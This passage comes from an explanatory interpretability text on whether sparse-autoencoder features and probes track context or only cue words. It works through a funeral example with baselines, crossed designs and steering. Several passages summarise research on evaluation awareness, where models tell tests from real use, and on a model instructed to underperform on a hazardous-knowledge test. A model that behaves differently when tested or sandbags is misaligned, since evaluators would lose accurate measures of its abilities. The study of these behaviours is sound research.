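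A baseline's failure is weaker evidence than its success. As Barenholtz points out, averaged static embeddings ignore word order and give each word a single vector, so they show the least that word associations can achieve. A language model may have better representations of the same words. The run with 20,000 neutral sentences offers a stricter baseline. For each text, the researcher adds up the feature's values for the individual words. If this sum predicts the feature's actual value on the cue-free texts, the context has added little.

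A baseline trained on the originals can also miss cues that occur only in the rewordings, such as "a handful of earth". A second copy of the baseline, trained on part of the cue-free set and tested on the rest, can detect them. Some difference in wording is unavoidable, but if this copy does well, the researcher can identify the words with the largest weights and rewrite the texts that contain them.

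### Ask readers what is happening

A text that contains no cues but also doesn't describe a funeral would pass every check so far. People who did not write the texts should therefore read them, mixed with texts about other occasions, and say in their own words what is happening. Asking them "Is this a funeral?" would supply the answer. The researcher also needs to ask the model what is happening in each text.

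Using a strong language model as one more test for leftover cues would be a mistake. A classifier that processes words in context may recognise the funeral in "Six of them carried her father up the hill that morning" from the meaning of the sentence. Its success is a sign that the text still conveys the occasion, and discarding every text it recognises would leave only texts that describe nothing in particular. For this reason, the contextual classifier in Keeman's emotion battery belongs with the human readers, whereas a word list such as VADER belongs with the baselines.

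Sentence embeddings are an intermediate case because they come from a model that reads the whole sentence but may still depend heavily on its words. *Structured but Silent* used them as a baseline alongside word counts. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the embeddings identified all the required capabilities for 37%, about the same as word counts at 39%, while probes on Llama 3.1 8B did so for 60%. The embeddings' low score makes the probes' result more convincing. If the embeddings had scored well, it would have been unclear whether their score came from the words or the meaning.

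### Compare the feature with the baseline

The following numbers are invented AUROCs. AUROC is another name for the AUC used so far, which here is the chance that a random funeral text scores higher than a random non-funeral text.

| What is scored | Originals | Synonym swaps | Cue-free set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged static embeddings | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| The funeral feature | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

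On the originals, the words alone separate the two kinds of text slightly better than the feature does, so the feature's 0.96 is no evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary. After the synonym swaps, the baseline loses only 0.04. It is a word detector by construction, so the swaps left the cue vocabulary in place. The feature's loss of only 0.02, which many researchers would report as stability under paraphrase, is therefore no evidence against word-cue detection.

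In the last column, the baseline is now close to chance, but the feature still ranks a funeral text above another text 82% of the time. Something other than the vocabulary the baseline uses must be contributing. The score may have fallen from 0.96 to 0.82 because the feature responds partly to words, because the model failed to identify the occasion in some texts, or because the feature is unstable for unrelated reasons. If the baseline had scored 0.78 on this set, the feature's 0.82 would have been little evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

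How firmly these results support a conclusion depends on the number of texts. With 100 funeral texts and 100 others, a standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.46 to 0.62 for the baseline's 0.54 and 0.76 to 0.88 for the feature's 0.82. The difference of 0.28 has an interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.38 if the two errors are independent. With 20 texts of each kind, the interval for the difference would run from 0.06 to 0.50, and the baseline's interval would reach 0.72, so the researcher could not conclude that the set is free of vocabulary cues. The difference of 0.01 after the synonym swaps is well within sampling error at either sample size.

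A bootstrap gives better intervals because it can account for how the texts are related. The researcher draws originals at random with replacement, keeping all rewordings of each original together, then recomputes both AUROCs and their difference on the same draw. This is repeated a few thousand times. Treating five rewordings each of 100 originals as 500 independent texts makes the intervals too narrow. Barenholtz resampled whole topics for the same reason.

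### Compare retention with unrelated texts

An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a feature's value halves on every text. Stability therefore has to be measured separately. The usual measure is retention, which is, of the texts that activate a feature, the share whose paraphrases also activate it.

Retention means little without knowing how often the feature would have been active anyway. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured both for rarely active SAE features in GPT-2. Retention was 0.690 on true paraphrases, but the same features were active 0.452 of the time on mismatched paraphrases, which reworded some other text. So nearly two thirds of the apparent stability would have been there whatever the second text was about. That is a lot for rare features, probably because the study averaged all the tokens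 of a text into one vector, and such averages resemble each other more than single tokens do.

The difference, 0.238, is a better measure of what the paraphrase itself preserved. Retention can also be a misleading target. When Huang and colleagues trained the SAE to keep features active on paraphrases, retention rose to 0.755, but activity on mismatched paraphrases also rose, to 0.507, so the difference hardly changed.

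For the funeral feature, the mismatched texts should include rewordings about weddings and graduations as well as tax returns, because almost any feature related to ceremonies would be inactive on the tax returns.

### When the SAE is the unstable part

A feature can also switch off while the funeral and the funeral words are both still there. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied 1,000 prompts and recorded which features were active in 27 SAEs at the last token of a phrase that every variant kept. Adding an irrelevant sentence before the phrase, such as one about an office window in front of one about concert tickets, switched off 46.9% of the features that had been active at that token. Replacing a word elsewhere in the prompt, such as one person's name with another's, switched off only 13.3%. Position may explain part of this difference, because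 the added sentence always came before the phrase, while a replaced word could come after it, where it can't affect the phrase's activations.

Bolik and colleagues found similar instability after much smaller additions. They compared the features active on a noun, such as "shovel", with those active on the same noun after an adjective, as in "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, but typically 20% to 60% of the noun's features switched off, and adding more adjectives switched off more of them. They caution that this may not hold for paraphrases.

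Part of the explanation is how SAEs decide which features are active. In a TopK SAE, only the k features with the highest scores can be active at once, so a feature can drop out because another now scores higher. Huang and colleagues sorted active features by how far they were above this cutoff. Of those closest to it, 94.1% were lost in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. An SAE with a separate learned threshold for each feature showed the same pattern, with losses ranging from 61.8% nearest the threshold to 1.5% furthest above it. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, but made the SAE worse for this test by lowering the retention of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497.

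When a feature fails on the cue-free set, the changed context may be partly responsible. A cue-free text has different sentences around every token, and the results above suggest that such changes alone can switch off many features. The researcher can estimate this effect with control edits that keep every funeral word and add an irrelevant sentence of similar length. If the feature stays active on 70% of the edited originals and 65% of the cue-free texts, the missing vocabulary explains little of the loss. If the figures are 95% and 20%, it probably explains most of the loss, provided that readers and the model still recognised the funeral in the cue-free texts. The published averages can't replace this control because they cover all active features, including many that were barely above their cutoff.

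It also helps to record the feature's score before the SAE applies its cutoff. Scores just below the cutoff and far below it both count as "inactive", but only a score far below it suggests that the feature has lost what it was responding to. Bolik and colleagues found that, among the lost features that had been active in an earlier layer, about 80% had scores near zero on the noun and few had clearly negative ones.

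## What do tests with the cue words but a different context add?

Removing the cue words from a text about a funeral shows whether a feature can be active without them, but not what the feature does when the words occur and there is no funeral. Suppose a feature is active on every cue-free description of a funeral and also on any party invitation that contains the word "funeral". It would pass both the neighbour swaps and the cue-free set but still push the invitation towards solemnity.

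### Crossing the occasion with the words

A crossed design for the funeral feature has four kinds of text. In this example, the user asks for the same kind of help in all four.

| | With funeral words | Without funeral words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funeral | Dad's funeral was this morning. Could you help me write a few lines to everyone who came? | We carried Dad up the hill this morning and came home without him. Could you help me write a few lines to everyone who came? |
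| No funeral | We're playing the album "Funeral" at my birthday party. Could you help me write a few lines to everyone who's coming? | We're playing the album "Parade" at my birthday party. Could you help me write a few lines to everyone who's coming? |

Let Y(context, cue) be the feature's average value on one kind of text, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Y11 is then the average on funeral texts with funeral words, and Y01 is the average on texts like the request about the album "Funeral". The context effect is the difference that the occasion makes, averaged over texts with and without cue words:

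context effect = ½[(Y11 − Y01) + (Y10 − Y00)]

The cue effect is the difference that the words make, averaged over texts with and without a funeral:

cue effect = ½[(Y11 − Y10) + (Y01 − Y00)]

The two effects always add up to Y11 − Y00, the gap between ordinary funeral texts and ordinary texts about other things. Researchers usually find a feature by looking for a large gap like this. The formulas split the gap into a part due to the occasion and a part due to the words.

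Suppose that Y11 = 0.90, Y10 = 0.35, Y01 = 0.70 and Y00 = 0.05. The context effect is ½(0.20 + 0.30) = 0.25, and the cue effect is ½(0.55 + 0.65) = 0.60. This is a mixed feature, and about 70% of the gap between Y11 and Y00 comes from the cue words. Its value is twice as high on the album request (0.70) as on the message about carrying Dad up the hill (0.35).

The two effects do not describe a feature completely. The interaction, (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00), measures how much more the occasion matters when cue words are present. The table uses invented values to compare the mixed feature with four others.

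| Feature | Y11 | Y10 | Y01 | Y00 | Context effect | Cue effect | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distributed word detector | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Context feature | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Active if either is present | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.425 | −0.85 |
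| Active only if both are present | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.85 |

The last two features have identical effects, but one is active on both the album request and the plain message about Dad, while the other is active on neither. A researcher should therefore report all four averages, not just the two effects.

Harmful and harmless texts can also have different average scores even when many of their individual scores overlap. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on 450 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same material, since similar language can describe deploying malware or analysing it after an attack. A probe can score every harmful request above its harmless partner even though no single threshold separates the two groups. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests score 0.8 and 0.6 in one pair and 0.5 and 0.3 in another, the harmless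 request in the first pair scores higher than the harmful request in the second.

### Ways to use the words without the occasion

Texts that use funeral words without describing a funeral are easier to write than descriptions of a funeral that avoid those words. They can be written in several ways, which test different things.

Some cue words have a second meaning, as in "a grave mistake" or "the ship's wake". A feature that is active on these phrases responds to the form of the word. Inactivity is much less informative, because the feature could still be a detector of funeral words in their usual sense. "Coffin" and "hearse" have no common second meaning to test.

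Any cue word can be quoted in a text where nobody has died, as in the album title example. A spelling test can include several, such as "hearse", "mourners" and "condolences", so a distributed word detector should be strongly active on it.

Negation keeps the cue word's usual sense but indicates that the occasion isn't happening, as in "This isn't a funeral, so wear something bright." In "A funeral is the last thing we're planning", the model processes "funeral" before it reaches the words that rule one out, so a high feature value at "funeral" isn't evidence that the feature only detects the word. The value at the end of the sentence is more informative.

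A fourth option is to replace the cue words with related words or opposites that call for a different style, such as "wedding" for "funeral" or "birth" for "death". A broad word detector may still respond to these. If the feature activates as strongly for weddings as for funerals, it probably detects ceremonies or their vocabulary rather than occasions for solemnity.

Whether a text belongs in the "no funeral" row depends on what the researcher thinks the feature represents. For example, an essay on the price of Victorian funerals should activate a feature for the topic of funerals, but not one for occasions that call for a solemn style.

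The choice of texts can also change how well a probe appears to do. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes for unsafe prompts beat text-only classifiers on XSTest, where alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe prompts (AUC 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text-only classifier). At their default threshold, however, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in OR-Bench, another prompt collection.

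The cleanest comparisons keep nearly every word and change the situation. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' prompts, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Only the dose changes, from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. Early layers showed no systematic difference, but in late layers the "terrified" feature was more active for the dangerous dose. This is hard to explain as detection of frightening words, because neither number is frightening by itself.

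Another of their comparisons is less convincing. The user says that a marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words either way. In late layers, the "happy" feature still differed on the shared words, but attention may just have carried "hard" or "good" forward to them.

### Programming keywords in strings and comments

In code, a parser can confirm that a keyword occurs without its usual function. The Python keyword "break" ends a loop, but inside a string or a comment it is only text. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) used this distinction to study a small model that OpenAI trained on Python code. The model has eight layers, each with 2,048 MLP outputs, or units.

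Wilam chose 58 constructs and built-in objects that have a distinctive keyword. For each one, he generated 50 programs that contain the keyword in a string, a comment, a longer variable name (such as "breakdown_count"), a dictionary key or a printed message. He then compared the units active at the last token of these programs with the units active whenever a program contains the real construct. Units active only for the real construct count as concept-only.

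The table shows the concept-only share at layer 5, first among all active units and then among the most strongly active ones.

| Group | All active units | Most strongly active units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 single-statement constructs, such as "break" and "import" | 30.4% | 10 of 16 |
| 18 other constructs, such as "for" and "if" | 9.0% | 32 of 55 |
| 34 built-ins, such as "print" and "len" | 3.0% | 0 of 36 |

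At layer 1, almost no units were concept-only. By layer 5, some units distinguished a real "break" from the mere word, although most active units still responded to both. Wilam reports 62.5% for the strongest units of the single-statement constructs, but this represents only ten units across six constructs.

The definition of "concept-only" is also generous. For the table, a unit counted as responding to the keyword alone only if it was active in at least 80% of the 50 programs. A unit that responds to "break" in strings and comments but not in variable names could therefore count as concept-only. When Wilam lowered the threshold to 20%, the average concept-only share for syntactic constructs fell from 8.3% to 1.6%, though this also let more units into the constructs' own lists. The change made almost no difference among the strongest units.

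Other tokens could explain the activity of some of the remaining units. A "for" loop always comes with "in", a colon and an indented block, so a unit that detects this combination would be active for the loop and inactive for the word "for" in a comment. This explanation is less plausible for "import", which needs no indented block.

*CSP-Atlas* covers only the cells with cue words. A Python program can't contain a "break" statement without the word "break", so the cell with the context but no cue is empty for these constructs. The study can estimate Y11 − Y01 but not Y10 − Y00. A funeral feature is easier to test without the cue, because people can describe a funeral without naming it. Wilam also did not test whether the concept-only units affect what the model writes.

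### Benchmark format without a benchmark

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tests all four combinations of cue and context. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. In earlier work, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to separate test prompts from real requests, with an AUC of up to 0.83. It found that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that the probe could classify users' maths questions as tests. Benchmarks tend to have rigid formats such as multiple choice, which users rarely adopt. The cue here is format rather than vocabulary, but it can be confused with context in the same way.

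Devbunova took evaluation prompts from standard benchmarks and from MuTual, a dialogue dataset. The deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chatbot conversations, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote some of them as benchmark questions. The ordinary probe was trained only on standard benchmark questions and unedited user requests, while the retrained probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

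| Prompts | Context | Format | Ordinary probe | Retrained probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User requests as written | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With these shares as Y, the ordinary probe has a context effect of 0.02 and a format effect of 0.97, so it responded almost entirely to format. It classified 94.5% of the rewritten user requests as evaluation. A formal, academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, which suggests that the probe responded to structure rather than style of language.

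The retrained probe has a context effect of 0.96 and a format effect of 0.03. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the underlying concept once format no longer predicts the label.

Devbunova's probe may have learned to recognise datasets instead. All the evaluation prompts came from a few benchmarks, and all the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, either directly or through DeepSeek-V3. Devbunova trained the probe on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested it on the rest, so every source in the test was also in the training data. A probe that had learned to recognise each source would get the same scores.

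The 100% on MuTual is particularly suspicious because Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue, which contains little to suggest that anyone is testing a model. These lines were also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched lengths only for the ordinary probe's two training cells. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. We would expect this from a probe that recognises particular datasets, although the model may also just treat harmful requests as real ones.

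A researcher could leave one source out of the training data at a time and test the probe on it. DeepSeek-V3 should also rewrite evaluation prompts, so that traces of its style occur under both labels. Similarly, one person shouldn't write all the funeral examples without cue words while another writes all the album requests.

When only the format is controlled, a probe can still rely on word cues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use. A detector of words such as "benchmark" would separate these pairs very well.

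Larger models may depend less on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked models to explain why a prompt was or wasn't a test. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60% from models with 12 billion or more. They also traced the verdicts of two Phi-3 models to individual tokens. The most influential 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. Singh and Chaudhary interpret the wider spread as a sign that the larger model uses the prompt as a whole, but a detector that responds to many separate words would also spread its signal over many tokens.

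### What interventions add

A large context effect shows that a feature carries information about the occasion, but the model might not use that information to select a style. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from the philosopher Harding, under which a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information to perform its task. To check this, researchers must intervene by changing the activations and observing the output.

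The most relevant intervention removes the cue words' directions from the activations. From the words' activations in neutral sentences, the researcher finds the main directions in which the cue words stand out from ordinary words. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, the edited activation is

h′ = h − UUᵀh

The directions removed have to include what the funeral words share, because removing only the word-identity directions, which distinguish a word from its synonym, would leave a distributed word detector intact.

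The researcher makes this edit at every position in the feature's layer and later layers, and has the model reply to texts from all four cells. Readers who don't know which replies came from the edited model then rate how solemn each reply is.

The mixed feature in the simple model is w = 0.8u + 0.6v, where u is what funeral words share and v represents the occasion. Removing u lowers the feature's value on the album request from 0.62 to 0 but leaves its value on a cue-free funeral at 0.30. If the replies to cue-free texts stay solemn after u is removed, the language model can get from the occasion to the style without the cue-word directions. To find out whether w is part of how it does this, the researcher can then remove v as well and see whether the replies become less solemn.

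If removing the cue-word directions also removes the solemnity from replies to cue-free texts, the result is harder to interpret. The word "funeral" in a neutral sentence may make the model represent the occasion, in which case U contains part of v. The edit may also have damaged the model's writing in general. Removing random directions that account for the same variance is a useful control for such damage.

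Barenholtz used such a control in a related test on place names. He removed from Llama-2-7B's activations whatever a linear map could predict from static word vectors. This reduced the variation in latitude and longitude that a probe could explain from 88% to between 27% and 39%. Removing the same share of variance along random directions changed almost nothing. Most of the information the probe used therefore came from fixed word associations. However, the test measured only what a probe can decode from the activations, not what the model writes.

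Disabling parts of a model can also separate how it processes literal words from how it processes their meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* identifies attention heads that copy exact tokens and others that copy the meanings of whole words. When the researchers disabled 32 token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it produced a paraphrase. Disabling the meaning-copying heads impaired translation and tasks with synonyms and antonyms, but not literal copying.

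*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) uses these heads to isolate the corresponding parts of an activation. In the part that carries meaning, sums such as Athens − Greece + China gave the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for unedited activations. But this part still represents the meanings of individual words, so a distributed word detector could still work after token information is removed.

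### Why steering alone cannot decide

Steering is the opposite intervention, in which the researcher adds the feature's direction to the activations and checks whether the model writes more solemnly. If it does, the direction influences style, but as with the personality features, this doesn't show what activates the feature. A detector of funeral words could have the same influence, because a model that has learned to write solemnly around those words must connect the two somehow.

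Strong steering does not indicate an abstract representation either. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compares two ways of building a vector for a relation such as "opposite of". One adds up the outputs of the attention heads with the largest causal effect on the answer. The other uses the heads whose outputs are most similar for the same relation across English prompts, prompts in another language and multiple-choice questions. In each of the four models, the two methods' top ten heads had at most one head in common.

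Vectors from the heads with the strongest causal effect steered best when the format stayed the same. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to give the opposite of "salty". The vector from these heads on English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but the one from French prompts mostly promoted the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice questions promoted an opening bracket. Vectors from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases. Testing only in the original format would have favoured the vector that mixes the relation with the format.

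Steering can appear to work for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning. Nguyen and colleagues told a model to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their evaluation-awareness probe recovered less than 5% of the loss, while steering with an SAE feature for Japanese emoticons recovered up to 21.8%. The latter recovery brings accuracy to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the emoticon feature may just have disrupted the model enough to make it guess.

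### Could enough word detectors amount to a concept?

Someone could object that the distinction between word detectors and context features disappears if the set of words is large enough. Besides "coffin" and "hearse", a detector could give some weight to "lilies", "hill", "carried" and every other word in the language, according to how often each occurs in descriptions of funerals. It would then recognise most cue-free texts too. People also learn what a funeral is from the things that typically go with one, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept.

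Barenholtz's results support this objection. For stories that never name their emotion, averaged static word vectors identified the right one of 12 emotions 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. A language model's word associations are probably richer. On this view, a cue-free test reveals word-cue detection only when the detector's vocabulary is incomplete.

A longer list can make a word detector behave more like a context feature, as the objection says. But a set of word detectors has to combine their outputs. If it adds them up, as the averaged-embedding baseline does, each word contributes the same amount wherever it occurs. The objection therefore leads to testable predictions.

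New cue-free descriptions are one such test. No word in them is much more common in funeral texts than elsewhere, so the sum stays low even if the list contains every word in the language. If a feature is still active on many such texts by different writers, something other than the sum must be activating it.

The existing evidence on unfamiliar material does not clearly favour language models. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of a probe's training data, the probe's predictions for that continent's cities were less accurate than guessing their average location for each one. This was true whether the probe used static vectors or a language model's activations. However, this is a very demanding test of a linear probe, because the probe has to extrapolate beyond all the locations in its training data.

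Negation more directly challenges the idea that a model just adds up words. "It was a funeral, not a party" and "It was a party, not a funeral" contain the same words, so adding up a score for each word gives both sentences the same total. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that "not" can't contribute a fixed answer, because what it implies depends on the phrase it applies to. They gave six models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", as well as versions without "not".

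The models chose the right answer on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of the others. Yet adding "not" shifted their preferences in the right direction at least 95% of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Zhou and colleagues found that middle layers combine "not" with the phrase that follows and promote suitable alternatives, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". But attention heads in later layers promote associates of the negated word, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". Disabling attention in the later layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. So these models both combine words and rely on associations with single words, and a given feature could reflect either.

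Sofroniew and colleagues saw a similar change across layers. In early layers, their emotion features were about equally active at the emotion word in "feeling" and "not feeling" sentences. By the late layers, this activity had dropped to near zero in the "not feeling" sentences but remained high in the "feeling" sentences.

A negation test has to rule out simpler explanations, because the negated texts may contain telltale words of their own. Averaged static word vectors can't process negation, but in Barenholtz's test of a "pain" direction they still gave descriptions of painless injuries much lower scores than descriptions of painful ones, probably because the painless descriptions contained words typical of numbness.

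A feature may also respond to the negation itself. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) describes an SAE feature in a Gemma model that is active on negation words and one in a Llama model that is active on other tokens in negated contexts. A useful control puts "not" where it doesn't negate the funeral, as in "It was not raining when the funeral began". A feature that tracks the occasion should stay active on that sentence.

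Word order provides the strictest test, since two texts can contain exactly the same words. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that a plain sum of concepts can't distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. They propose that models bind each item to its role:

h = Σ f_i ⊗ r_i

Here f_i is the vector for an item, r_i is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. "Actor" therefore contributes something different as subject than as object. In sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", linear probes identified both the subject and the object with high accuracy from a single activation. A sum of word vectors would encode that both people were present but not who will see whom.

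So the activations contain information about roles, but this does not show that the funeral feature uses it. One way to test this is to compare "We left the party for the funeral" with "We left the funeral for the party". Any sum over words gives both sentences the same score because they contain the same words, while a context feature read at the end should be higher for the first. A detector that gives more weight to recent words would also get this pair right, because the destination comes last. Moving the destination to the front, as in "For the funeral, we left the party", removes that shortcut because the most recent cue is then "party".

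A set of word detectors can get all of these sentences right only if something combines their outputs according to each word's role and whether the sentence negates it. On these texts, the combined system would make the same predictions as a context feature, so whether to still call it a set of word detectors would be a question of terminology.
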